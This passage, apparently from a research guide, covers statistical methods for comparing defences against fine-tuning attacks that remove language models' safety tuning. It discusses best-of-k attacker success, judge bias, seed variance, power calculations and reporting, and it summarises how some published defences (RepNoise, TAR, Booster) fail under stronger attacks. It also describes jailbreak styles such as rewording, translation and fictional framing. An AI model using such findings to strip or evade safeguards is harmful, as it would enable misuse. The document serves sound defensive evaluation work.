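best of *k* runs: E[max(A₁, A₂, …, Aₖ)]

Suppose LoX had only three possible results, 12%, 38% and 77%, and each was equally likely. An attacker who tried three times would have about a 70% chance (1 − (2/3)³) of reaching 77% at least once. For each condition, the table gives the expected success rate of the attacker's best run, under the same assumption about the three published runs.

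| Attempts | No defence | LoX | SafeInst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.3% | 42.3% | 14.0% |
| 3 | 88.3% | 64.5% | 19.1% |
| 10 | 89.9% | 76.3% | 22.8% |

LoX's benefit falls from 42 points with one attempt to 24 with three and 14 with ten. The real benefit could be even smaller, since three runs are too few to rule out results above 77%.

Comparing defences by their average result or by the attacker's best of several runs can also reverse their ranking. If one defence always holds the attack to a 40% success rate, and another holds it to 10% in half of runs and 60% in the other half, the second has the lower average, 35%. But an attacker who takes the best of three runs can expect about 54% against the second defence, compared with 40% against the first.

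Qi, Wei and colleagues distinguish average-case safety, which concerns ordinary users who might weaken a model by accident, from worst-case security, which concerns attackers who do so deliberately. The average run suits the first problem and research into what a defence usually does. Identity shifting is deliberate, so the attacker's best run is normally a better measure of the danger. Someone with the weights can easily repeat the attack, try some harmful requests on each model and keep the most compliant one. Because defenders cannot control an attacker's seeds, Qi, Wei and colleagues recommend reporting a defence's worst result across seeds. A customer of a fine-tuning service must submit each attempt as a separate job, which the vendor can inspect, so a small *k* may be realistic there.

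A best-run figure means little without *k*, the number of tries per request, and *k* must be the same for both defences. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which a new jailbreak scored 89% and an older one 31%. In effect, the new method needed only one success in 392 tries at each request, while the older one had a single try. With 392 independent tries, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

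Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing the attempts each was allowed. An attack that rewords requests succeeded 64% of the time with five separate searches, while one that uses a fictional scenario succeeded 32% of the time with one answer. When each had at most five answers and the rewording attack had a single search, the rewording attack succeeded 16% of the time and the fictional scenario 66%. Because both the number of tries and the structure of the search changed, the reversal does not show the effect of either alone.

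An attacker can also keep all *k* fine-tuned models and put every request to each of them. The relevant measure is then the share of requests that at least one model answers. For the three LoX runs, this share is between 77% and 100%, depending on how many of the same requests the models answered. Narrowing that range requires the result for each request in addition to the published success rates.

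### What has to match

A fair comparison holds constant everything the attacker controls and lets each defence change only what its defender could change.

| Condition | What should be the same for both defences |
|---|---|
| Control of fine-tuning | Who runs the training, and what that person can alter |
| Starting model | The weights and safety tuning before either defence |
| Attack data | The examples, and whether each run shuffles them |
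| Training | Batch size, epochs, learning rate, software, and whether all weights change or only LoRA's additional ones |
| Prompt template | The conversation format and system prompt, in training and in testing |
| Decoding | Temperature, length limit and number of answers per request |
| Test requests | The full list, with no overlap with the data that trained the defence |
| Judge | The model version, instructions and cut-off |

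The first thing to hold equal is who controls fine-tuning, because that determines which defences can be compared. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a set of standard tests for models with downloadable weights, groups defences by whether they act before release, during fine-tuning or afterwards. Defences that act during or after fine-tuning need a vendor in control of the process, so safety examples, the secret string, restrained first tokens and repair with one example are ruled out against an attacker who has the weights, however low their attack success rates. LoX remains in the comparison because it acts before release.

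Runs with the same number of epochs can have different numbers of updates. In the LoX tests, an undefended run made 20 updates, two per epoch. SafeInst adds an example that doesn't fit into those two batches, so each epoch has three updates and the whole run has 30, unless the software drops incomplete batches. Holding epochs equal is reasonable for testing what happens under a vendor's standard procedure. A researcher who wants to isolate the effect of the refusals should also test an undefended model with 30 updates.

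The strength of the attack can decide whether a defence appears to work. Hossain and colleagues tested Booster, the defence that simulates a harmful training step, with an attack they had deliberately weakened. A tuned version of Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 for every version of Booster they tried. Two sound papers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about Booster because their attacks differed in strength.

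A defence that withstands one type of attack data may not withstand another. RepNoise held up in its developers' tests, which used openly harmful examples. When Qi, Wei and colleagues instead fine-tuned the defended model on 100 identity-shifting examples, over five runs, it largely went back to answering harmful questions. These examples contained nothing harmful that could have taught it the answers, so RepNoise had probably hidden the harmful information rather than removed it.

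### How software, settings and template changed a verdict

Qi, Wei and colleagues showed that new random seeds could defeat RepNoise and TAR, a defence meant to stop knowledge of biological weapons from being restored. They also found that whether each defence appeared to work depended on details that many papers barely mention.

They attacked RepNoise both with its developers' training software and with a widely used trainer from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and publishes tools for them. The model, data and main training settings were the same, but the attack with the Hugging Face trainer was more consistent and left the defended model as vulnerable as the undefended one. The developers' software mistakenly trained the model to predict the prompt and the padding (meaningless tokens that bring examples to equal length) as well as the answer.

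Qi, Wei and colleagues attribute the change to the trainer, but according to their appendix, the model always chose the most probable token in the first test and sampled at a temperature of 0.9 in the second. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the trainer. They also found that 75.3% of RepNoise's test items appeared in the data used to train and attack it, which makes it hard to tell how the defence would handle new questions.

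A fault in the software for testing TAR could silently replace random shuffling with a fixed order or override the seed the researcher had chosen. Someone using it with five seeds might have repeated the same order five times and concluded that the result was stable.

Small changes to the attack's settings also mattered. Two attacks on TAR differed only in how the learning rate changed during training. One gave widely varying results and sometimes failed, while the other succeeded consistently. TAR's developers had reported that training with LoRA largely defeated the defence.

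The prompt template changed TAR's test score even before any attack. The first released model scored about 25% on bare questions, no better than guessing, but the same weights scored above 45% in Llama-3's usual chat format. Qi, Wei and colleagues also had to change the scoring. The original test compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but the model now wrote full answers, so GPT-4o or a person had to identify the chosen option. The developers' second release did not show this jump in score.

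*Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026), which argues that current safety tests are unreliable, reports similar sensitivity to set-up for a prompt-based attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across several reasonable set-ups with a system prompt, but was 47% without one. Storing the weights less precisely, a common way to save memory, lowered the rate from 77% to 71%. A difference of 10 percentage points between two defences from separate papers could easily come from details like these.

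### Judge errors that more runs cannot remove

Repeating an attack averages out chance, but a judge's systematic errors remain. The effect depends on two properties of the judge: its true positive rate (TPR), the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of real failures that it counts as successes. On average,

measured ASR = TPR × true ASR + FPR × (1 − true ASR)

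*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) uses an equivalent formula to show that the measured rate is biased unless the judge is perfect. The judge's false positives and false negatives can cancel out at one particular success rate, but researchers can't rely on that.

With the error rates that Xie and colleagues reported for their judge, a defence that stopped every attack would still have a measured attack success rate of 12%, and a model that complied with everything would have a measured rate of 86%. If the error rates are the same for two defences, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR (the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate), which is 0.74 here. A real difference of 50 points would appear as 37, but the ranking would not change.

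Error rates that differ between defences are more dangerous because they can make equally effective defences appear to differ. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have the same true success rate and the judge is equally accurate on both. The error rates in the table follow from their figures.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
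| True positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

Running the comparison a thousand times would not remove the 14-point gap and would only make it look more certain. Checking that the judge is equally accurate overall on both models would not reveal the problem either.

Defences can plausibly cause such differences because they change how a model writes. One may produce plain refusals that any judge recognises, while another produces odd or broken text. Beyer and colleagues cite earlier work in which a judge gave more false positives for models with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. They also compared two popular judges on more than five million answers and found model-specific biases of up to 24%, even among four models derived from Mistral-7B.

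*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a more pessimistic result from a human audit, in which leading judges were on average no better than a coin flip on the unusual answers that attacks produce. The audit did not cover changes caused by defences, and it left attacks that alter the weights to future work, so it may understate or overstate the judges' accuracy on identity-shifting attacks.

If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula that amounts to

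corrected ASR = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For Model B, the correction gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50, and Model A also returns to 0.50. The correction fails for a judge that guesses at random, because its TPR and FPR are equal and the formula divides by zero.

People have to label a sample of answers to estimate the judge's error rates, with a separate sample for each defence. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 answers by hand for any new attack or defence. If half of those are failed attacks and the judge wrongly counts 30% of them as successes, the standard error of that 30% is about 6.5 points. A sample of this size is large enough to reveal a serious bias but too small to correct a success rate to within a few points. For a very strong defence, the sample may also contain too few real successes to estimate the TPR.

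Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can matter when each request is sent many times. They sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 100 times each and counted a request as a success if any answer succeeded. The success rate was 100% when judged by a program that looks for refusal phrases, 80% by a trained classifier, and 50% by Qwen3-30B, which scored how specific and convincing each answer was. One researcher's informal reading of the answers put the rate at about 42%. With a single answer per request, all three automatic judges gave 0%.

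The more answers a judge scores, the more likely it is to count at least one failed answer as a success. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of failed answers, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 100 failed answers is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Some answers without a refusal phrase were incoherent text with a few words from the request. The checks also selected among the 100 answers in different ways, so the gap between 100% and 50% reflects differences in selection as well as judging. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment or validate the Qwen3 judge against independent labels.

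The same paper shows that the choice of judge can reverse a ranking. An attack that translates requests into less common languages ranked first of eight under the phrase check, with a 96.0% success rate, and last under Qwen3, with 2.7%. On one model, 31 of the 50 selected answers only translated the request back into English.

The test requests can also introduce errors that repetition will not fix. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities that a published list labels harmful, and found only one that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered. A defence that makes a model refuse such requests would appear safer on that list, although it may only have made the model more cautious.

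### Comparing defences across attack settings

Testing two defences with the same attack settings makes the comparison fair at those settings, but the result may not hold at others. In the original tests of identity shifting, GPT-3.5 Turbo looked much safer than Llama-2-7b-Chat after three epochs but less safe after ten. The ranking of two defences could also reverse as the number of epochs changes.

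Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose reporting the success rate for every setting tested, along with the best and the mean. They add two summary measures. The first shows how far the best setting stands above the average one:

sensitivity = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

A value of 0 means all settings work equally well, and a value near 1 means the best setting is far above the average. The second measure, union coverage, is the share of requests that succeed under at least one setting.

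Across nine settings of an attack in which one model repeatedly rewrites a prompt for another, the best setting succeeded on 69% of requests to Mistral-7B and the mean was 39.7%, which gives a sensitivity of 0.425. Union coverage, the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeded, was 88%, because different settings worked on different requests. For an attack that uses a coded alphabet, the best of 36 settings reached 81% on the same model and the mean was only 16%, but at least one setting succeeded on every request. Some of the extra coverage may come from making more attempts, which would also raise coverage if an attacker repeated one setting.

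These measures also work for fine-tuning. If the settings are 3, 5 and 10 epochs, the sensitivity of the original attack is 0.45 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.10 on Llama-2. Testing only one of these settings would therefore be much less representative for GPT-3.5 Turbo than for Llama-2. But the success rate at each setting comes from a single run, so the best rate is probably partly luck. Because identity shifting varies so much between runs, each setting needs repeated runs before its rate can count as the best.

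A defence's average result depends on which attack settings a researcher includes. TAR's developers averaged results over 28 attacks, of which 20 were versions of the same fine-tuning attack on the same data. Only two used LoRA, the method that largely defeated the defence, so those failures had little effect on the average. Adding many weak attack settings would improve any defence's average without making the defence safer.

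Hossain and colleagues instead try 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, and report the most harmful result that leaves the model usable. This suits an attacker who can experiment freely, and the search is the same size for each model. The defences also need equal tuning, because a defence with carefully chosen settings has an advantage over one that runs on its defaults.

### Testing whether the model is still useful

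A model can have a low attack success rate (ASR) because it is broken, as when LoX at high strength produced nonsensical answers, or because it refuses everything. A comparison should therefore test usefulness as well as ASR.

TAR shows why the type of test matters. Qi, Wei and colleagues found that the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 65.7% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, while TAR's second release scored 55.0%. On school mathematics, where the model has to write out its answer, the score fell from 74.4% to 4.8%. The model often wrote nonsense, which a test that only compares the probabilities of four letters can miss. TAR also made the model answer general harmful requests more often, raising the rate on HEx-PHI from 4.3% to 18.8%.

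Testing for excessive refusal requires harmless requests that sound dangerous. Beyer and colleagues give the example "How do I stab a balloon to make it pop?" A defence that makes the model refuse this question lowers the attack success rate partly by refusing ordinary users. Most papers on defences test general ability, but few include requests of this kind.

Researchers should also test whether the model is still useful after the attack. Hossain and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, falls by no more than 10% of its starting value. When they searched for the most harmful result without this limit, one attack reduced Qwen3-8B's score from 59% to 18%. A model with such a large drop may agree to every harmful request but give little useful help.

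That limit protects against overstating an attack, but it does not measure how much the defence itself lowers the model's score. TAR had already reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18% before any attack, partly because the model stopped following the required answer format. A defended model that starts at 18% could lose less than two points under attack and stay within the limit. Evaluations should therefore compare the defended model's score before the attack with the undefended model's score.

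Whether a loss of usefulness counts against a defence depends on when it happens. If the model stops being useful only when someone tries to remove its safeguards, the defence has arguably worked, because the attacker ends up with nothing of value. But the defence has failed its intended users if the model stops being useful before release or after a customer's ordinary fine-tuning. To distinguish these cases, evaluators need to run the same usefulness test on the defended model before any fine-tuning, after harmless fine-tuning and after the attack.

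## How many runs a comparison needs

Chance can make one defence look better than another even when both face the same attack under the same conditions. Three runs of each can rule this out only if the runs agree closely or the gap is very large. Three are too few to reliably detect LoX's average benefit of 42 points over no defence. If runs vary as much as Perin and colleagues found, detecting a benefit of that size takes about seven runs with LoX and seven without, and detecting one of 20 points takes more than twenty of each.

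### Testing the 42-point gap

On the main Llama-2 model, the attack success rates were 85%, 78% and 90% without a defence and 12%, 38% and 77% with LoX. A significance test calculates a p-value from such results, which is the probability that chance would produce a gap at least this large if the defence had no effect. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

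Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, recommend Welch's t-test for comparing algorithms in reinforcement learning, where results also vary widely between seeds. This test allows the two conditions to have different spreads, which matters here because the standard deviation is 6.0 points without a defence and 32.7 with LoX. The first step is the standard error of the gap:

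√(6.0²/3 + 32.7²/3) ≈ 19.2 points

The second step divides the gap by its standard error:

t = 42 / 19.2 ≈ 2.2

If the true deviations were known, any *t* above 1.96 would be significant. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a deviation, so the test sets a higher bar. How much higher depends on the degrees of freedom, which reflect how much information the runs contain about the spread. With *a* = 6.0²/3 and *b* = 32.7²/3, and three runs in each condition, they are

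(a + b)² / (a²/2 + b²/2) ≈ 2.1

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the three LoX runs, which give only two degrees of freedom, so the comparison as a whole has about 2.1. With so few, *t* would have to exceed about 4.05 to be significant at the 5% level, but it is only 2.2, and the p-value is about 0.15. The 95% confidence interval for the benefit runs from −36 to 120 points. A benefit of 120 points is impossible, which shows how poorly a method designed for bell-shaped data suits a few widely scattered percentages.

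A permutation test does not assume that the results follow a bell curve. If LoX had no effect, any three of the six results could equally well have been the LoX ones. There are 20 ways to choose three from six, and the real arrangement has the largest possible gap between the two groups because every LoX result is below every undefended one. The reverse arrangement has an equally large gap in the other direction, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

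With three runs per condition, the lowest p-value this test can give is 0.10, however good the defence is. With four runs there are 70 arrangements and the lowest possible p-value is 0.029. With five it is 0.008. LoX reached 0.10 only narrowly, because its worst run (77%) was one point below the lowest undefended run (78%). Two more successful answers in that LoX run would have raised the p-value to 0.20.

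The table applies both tests to all three pairs of conditions.

| Comparison | Gap between averages | Welch's t-test | Permutation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence and LoX | 42 points | p ≈ 0.15 | p = 0.10 |
| No defence and SafeInst | 70 points | p ≈ 0.0003 | p = 0.10 |
| LoX and SafeInst | 28 points | p ≈ 0.27 | p = 0.20 |

The evidence that SafeInst works is much stronger than the evidence that it beats LoX. SafeInst's permutation p-value is no lower than LoX's only because three runs cannot give a lower one. Welch's test takes into account how closely the SafeInst runs agree, but its very low p-value depends on the assumption that results follow a bell curve, and six results are too few to confirm that.

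Three runs can be enough when results vary very little between runs. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on language model design, a new design beat each of three alternatives with a p-value below 0.005, using three seeds per design. The differences between seeds were much smaller than the gaps between the new design and the alternatives, which were themselves small.

### What a p-value of 0.15 means

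The LoX result is weak evidence of a benefit. It does not show that LoX has no benefit, because Welch's test with three runs per condition would detect a true benefit of 42 points only about a quarter of the time if the standard deviations were as measured.

Colas and colleagues describe a small study that missed a real difference. They compared two versions of a reinforcement-learning algorithm with five seeds each and got a p-value of 0.10. They calculated that a study of this size had a 51% chance of missing a difference as large as the one they measured. With ten seeds each, the p-value was 0.0037.

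Small studies can also find differences that don't exist. Colas and colleagues compared an algorithm with itself, using two sets of five seeds, and got a p-value of 0.031. Earlier, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) split ten runs of a single configuration into two groups of five and got a p-value of 0.0016 by applying the test across the whole of training.

For reasons like these, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) advises against dividing results into significant and non-significant ones. It recommends giving a confidence interval, which shows the effects compatible with the data. For LoX, these effects range from substantial harm to an almost complete defence.

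### Why bootstrap intervals mislead with three runs

Researchers often calculate confidence intervals with the bootstrap, which doesn't assume that results follow a bell curve. A program draws new sets of runs at random from the observed ones, allowing repeats, and calculates the gap each time. The middle 95% of those gaps forms the interval.

For LoX, the bootstrap gives an interval from about 9 to 71 points. The interval excludes zero, but this is weaker evidence of a benefit than it looks, because the bootstrap can only reuse the six observed results. Every resampled gap must therefore lie between 1 and 78 points. If one in five LoX runs ended at 95%, a sample of three would contain no such run about half the time, and the bootstrap could not correct for its absence.

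Colas and colleagues measured the false positive rates of the bootstrap and Welch's test by repeatedly splitting runs of a single algorithm into two groups. With five runs per group, the bootstrap's rate was about 10% instead of the intended 5%, while the rate for Welch's test was only slightly above 5%. They advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. Agarwal and colleagues checked bootstrap intervals against 200 runs of one algorithm and also found that intervals from three runs were too narrow, even though each run covered 26 games.

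### Planning the number of runs

A researcher can estimate how many runs a comparison needs before starting it. The main choices are the smallest gap worth detecting and the power, which is the probability of getting a significant result if a gap of that size exists. A common choice is 80% power at the 5% significance level. The number of runs in each condition is then

n = 7.85 × (σ₁² + σ₂²) / gap²

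where *σ₁* and *σ₂* are the run-to-run standard deviations. The 7.85 comes from the normal distribution. The true gap must be 1.96 standard errors for an average study to just reach significance, and another 0.84 for 80% of studies to reach it. The square of their sum is about 7.85.

| Standard deviations | 42-point gap | 20-point gap | 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 32.7 points | 5 runs each | 22 | 87 |
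| 6 and 6 points | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 32.7 and 32.7 points | 10 | 42 | 168 |

The number of runs needed quadruples if the gap is halved and falls to a quarter if both standard deviations are halved. Entries of 2 in the table are a minimum, because a single run can't show how much results vary.

When few runs are needed, the formula underestimates the number because it treats the standard deviations as known. With five runs per condition, Welch's test would detect the 42-point gap only about 60% of the time, and raising that to 80% takes about seven runs per condition. The 10-point gap with standard deviations of 6 also needs seven, rather than the six the formula gives. The correction hardly matters when the formula gives a larger number of runs.

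Stricter requirements raise the multiplier. For 90% power it is about 10.5, so the 22 runs in the table become 29. A study that compares three pairs of defences has three chances of a false alarm, and dividing the 5% false-alarm rate among them has almost the same effect on the number of runs. The formula applies only to comparisons of the average run. Comparing the attacker's best of several runs usually takes more runs, because each best result comes from a set of them.

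A related calculation helps with papers that report one run per defence. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, work out how far apart two single results must be to exceed ordinary variation between seeds. With deviations of 6 and 32.7, the threshold is

1.96 × √(6² + 32.7²) ≈ 65 points

With standard deviations of 6 points in both conditions, two single runs must differ by about 17 points before the difference can be distinguished from run-to-run variation. A single-run comparison can therefore establish a large effect if the results are stable, but it usually can't show whether they are.

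Other kinds of language model training have the same problem, though their results vary less. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, applies the formula to a deviation of about 5 points and finds that detecting a 5-point improvement takes 16 seeds per method, a 3-point improvement 44, and a 2-point improvement about 99. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a deviation of about 4.4 points between seeds when fine-tuning a model with 35 billion weights, which is larger than the effect of any change it tested to the data or training recipe.

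### How uncertain the deviation is

The planning formula depends on the standard deviations, which three runs estimate very poorly. If LoX's results followed a bell curve, the 95% interval for their true standard deviation would run from 17 points to more than 200. Success rates between 0% and 100% cannot have a true standard deviation above 50 points, so the three runs provide no useful upper limit. Detecting a 20-point gap would take 7 runs per condition if the standard deviation were 17 points, and 50 runs if it were 50 points.

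The standard deviation for the undefended model is just as uncertain, with an interval from about 3 to 38 points. The two intervals overlap, and a standard test for a difference in spread gives a p-value of about 0.07, so LoX may not make the results more variable.

Across the 15 combinations that Perin and colleagues tested in the LoX experiments, the median deviation was 6.4 points, and the headline setting's 32.7 was by far the largest. If every combination had the same true deviation, the best estimate would be about 12 points, and the chance that any of the 15 would show a deviation as large as 32.7 would be about 0.6%. The headline setting is therefore probably less stable than most, and a researcher could not safely estimate its deviation from neighbouring settings.

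Close agreement between two runs is not good evidence of stability either. With six directions and an *α* of 1, the first two LoX runs gave 40% and 41%, but the third gave 59%. On the Llama-2 model with less safety tuning, the first two undefended runs both gave 65%, but the third gave 78%. Stopping after two runs would have given standard deviations of 0.7 and 0 points instead of 10.7 and 7.5.

A small set of pilot runs, made before the main study to estimate the deviation, reduces this uncertainty. The table shows how much uncertainty remains when results follow a bell curve. If both conditions have the same deviation, the number of runs needed depends on the square of that deviation, so the estimated number of runs has a much wider range than the deviation itself.

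| Pilot runs | True deviation, as a multiple of the estimate | Runs needed, as a multiple of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 0.27 to 39 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 0.36 to 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 0.47 to 3.3 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 0.58 to 2.1 |

Small pilots also tend to underestimate the standard deviation. With three runs, the estimate is less than half the true value about 22% of the time, and a researcher using it would plan less than a quarter of the runs needed. Colas and colleagues describe a five-run pilot whose estimate is 40% too low, which is not unusual. A researcher relying on it would plan 7 runs per condition when 17 were needed.

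They recommend at least 20 pilot runs per algorithm, and a main study larger than the formula suggests. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, suggests a pilot of about ten. Ten seems a reasonable compromise for identity-shifting attacks if the researcher plans for a deviation somewhat above the pilot estimate.

Ginjala and colleagues fine-tuned a speech recognition model with six seeds and measured differences in accuracy between groups of speakers. They calculated that they would need between 1 and 94 runs per configuration, depending on the measure and the size of the effect. They consider such figures accurate only to an order of magnitude and take 94 to mean "more than anyone will train". They also warn against using a run count from another setting, because their own requirement more than halved when they used more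 training data.

A stable score on one test cannot replace the missing deviation either. In the same study, error rates differed between seeds by 0.04 points on speech like the training data, but by 8.57 points on a different collection of recordings. Models from different identity-shifting runs might likewise fit the ten training examples equally well but respond very differently to harmful requests.

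A standard deviation can also hide the shape of the results. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, the results fell into two clusters, but the second appeared only with the tenth seed. If a defence works in some runs and collapses in others, its average describes neither outcome well. The undefended Mistral results of 68%, 0% and 42% could come from two clusters or from one broad spread, and three runs are too few to tell which.

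### When a third replicate changed the conclusion

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, describe a conclusion that held after two repetitions but not after a third. They studied prompt-based attacks, not fine-tuning attacks, on models protected by several safeguards at once. A second safeguard helps most if it stops attacks that the first one misses, so they measured whether pairs of safeguards failed on the same harmful requests.

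Some requests are easier to get answered than others, so two sets of results will agree to some extent whatever safeguards are used. To allow for this, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack several times on the unprotected model and calculated the correlation between the runs. They counted overlap between two safeguards' results as a shared weakness only if those results correlated more strongly than the repeated runs did.

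On Llama-2-7b-chat, the first two replicates had a correlation of 0.504, and none of the 21 pairs of safeguards exceeded it. This matched the finding on Vicuna-7B and would have appeared to confirm it. But a third replicate had correlations of only 0.237 and 0.171 with the first two. This lowered the average correlation between replicates to 0.304, and eight pairs of safeguards exceeded that average.

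The baseline was too unstable to support any conclusion, so Alotaibi and Ahmed did not infer that those eight pairs shared a weakness. They called the two-replicate result a "cleaner and false reading". They attributed the instability to the attack's low success rate on this model, about 15 requests in 100. When so few attacks succeed, a handful of changed outcomes can alter a correlation considerably.

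A milder version of the problem occurred on Vicuna, where about 74% of requests succeeded. No pair exceeded the baseline after two replicates, but five pairs did after the third. The largest of these excesses was 0.026, far less than the differences between the three baseline estimates, so the overall conclusion stood.

### Getting more from a fixed number of runs

Equal numbers of runs are inefficient when one condition varies much more than the other. The most efficient split is proportional to their standard deviations, which would mean between five and six LoX runs for every undefended run. For a 20-point gap, 5 undefended runs and 25 LoX runs (30 in total) would be about as precise as 22 of each (44 in total).

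This saving depends on the standard deviation of the undefended runs, which could be anywhere from 3 to 38 points. A sensible plan would start with the same number of pilot runs for each condition, then give most of the remaining runs to the condition that varied more. Welch's test can handle unequal numbers of runs, but a permutation test of the averages can produce too many false positives when the conditions differ in both number of runs and spread.

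Using the same seeds in both conditions can also help. If an order of examples makes the attack stronger both with and without the defence, subtracting the results seed by seed removes part of that shared variation. The benefit is limited here because results vary much more with LoX than without it. Even if the paired results were perfectly correlated, the variance of the gap would fall by only about a third, from 36 + 1,069 = 1,105 to (32.7 − 6)² ≈ 713. A defence that changes the weights may also change which seeds it does badly on, and then pairing would help little.

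Another option is to reduce the variation. Verma found that training with numbers stored at lower precision cut the deviation between seeds to about a third, which reduced the required number of seeds from 56 to about 7. But a method that reduces variation may also change what the experiment measures. Fixing the order of the ten examples, for instance, would do so.

### Deciding when to stop

Researchers often add runs until a result looks clear. This makes false alarms more likely, because each test is another chance for a random gap to appear significant. Someone who tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches will find a difference between two identical defences about 14% of the time.

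Fixing the stopping rule in advance avoids this problem. One simple rule is to test after five runs per condition and again after ten, require a p-value below 0.025 each time, and stop at ten whatever the result. This keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. The first test needs at least five runs per condition because the lowest p-value a permutation test can reach is 0.008 with five runs but 0.029 with four, which is above the threshold.

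*AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) presents a more refined method for reinforcement learning. Researchers choose a maximum number of runs beforehand, then add runs in batches and apply permutation tests after each batch. The method sets the threshold for each round of tests to control the overall chance of a false positive, including when a study compares more than two algorithms.

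Their examples show that no single number of runs suits every comparison. With a maximum of 30 runs, the method distinguished two algorithms after five runs each on one simulated robot, but could not distinguish the same two after all 30 on another. Mathieu and colleagues describe the algorithms as performing equally on the second robot, but the result shows only that the study did not detect a difference. To show that two defences are equally good, a researcher would need a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any difference that matters.

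Few studies have used as many runs as these methods require. Mathieu and colleagues surveyed papers from a major machine learning conference in 2022 and found 18 that used a popular set of simulated robots. Eleven of them used three to five runs, and only three used more than ten.

### The cost of repeated runs

The usual objection to more runs is their cost, which is a serious problem for large models. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* repeated its training with three seeds at only one small scale, because doing so at every scale would have been too expensive. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that one common measure on their set of games would need 50 to 100 runs, which they considered impractical for most projects.

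The objection is much weaker for identity shifting because each attack uses so little training data. In the LoX experiments, a run processed only 100 training examples, counting repeats. Safety-tuning the main Llama-2 model beforehand took three passes through 65,600 examples, or 196,800 in total. Even the 174 runs needed to detect a 10-point gap (87 with LoX and 87 without) would process only 17,400 training examples, less than a tenth as many. Generating and judging 100 answers per run would add work, but the 44 runs needed to detect a 20-point gap should be feasible for a group that can safety-tune the model.

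Repeating the safety tuning for every seed would be far more expensive. If a researcher safety-tunes *M* models and attacks each one *R* times, the variance of the average success rate is

σ²_tuning / M + σ²_attack / (M · R)

where *σ_tuning* is the deviation between safety-tuned models and *σ_attack* is the deviation between attacks on the same model. With only one safety-tuned model, the first term stays the same however many attacks the researcher runs.

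If *σ_tuning* is 10 points (an invented figure) and *σ_attack* is 32.7, twelve attacks on one model give a standard error of 13.8 points. Four attacks on each of three models give 11.1, and one attack on each of twelve models gives 9.9. The first few extra models give most of the achievable improvement. When attacks vary this much, repeating them is the easiest way to start reducing the error.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, studied the same trade-off with a different slow step, the search for good training settings. Repeating everything 100 times, including the search, took 1,070 hours, while searching once and repeating the rest 100 times took 21 hours. The faster method left an error that more repetitions could not remove, but it worked much better when they varied every source of randomness outside the search than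 when they varied only the model's random starting weights.

For identity shifting, varying the random choices in fine-tuning and scoring takes few resources. Researchers could also vary the ten examples, since repeated runs with one set cannot show how results would differ with another. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* combined each of three independent draws of training data with eight seeds, and found that the training seed explained at most 10% of the variation. Most of the variation came from the data and from differences between individual runs that neither the seed nor the data explained.

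The runs a researcher needs also depend on the claim. A developer about to release one particular safety-tuned model needs to know how that model withstands the attack, and attacking it many times is enough. A claim that LoX improves safety-tuned models in general requires tests on several such models. For general claims, *The MultiBERTs* (2021) provides a bootstrap that accounts jointly for the original training seeds, the fine-tuning seeds and the choice of test items. The LoX runs on the main Llama-2 model all started from one round of safety tuning, so even a hundred more attacks would not show how LoX performs on a model tuned again with a different seed.

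## Reporting a comparison and checking someone else's

Readers can check a comparison of defences only if they can see the individual runs. Perin and colleagues list their LoX runs in an appendix, which shows that the average of 42.3% includes a run at 77%. When a paper reports only an average or a single run, readers can't tell how stable the result is.

### What to report

| What to report | Why readers need it |
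|---|---|
| The attack success rate (ASR) of every run | It shows outliers and clusters, and lets readers do their own tests |
| The number of runs, including any left out | Leaving out a bad run can change the conclusion |
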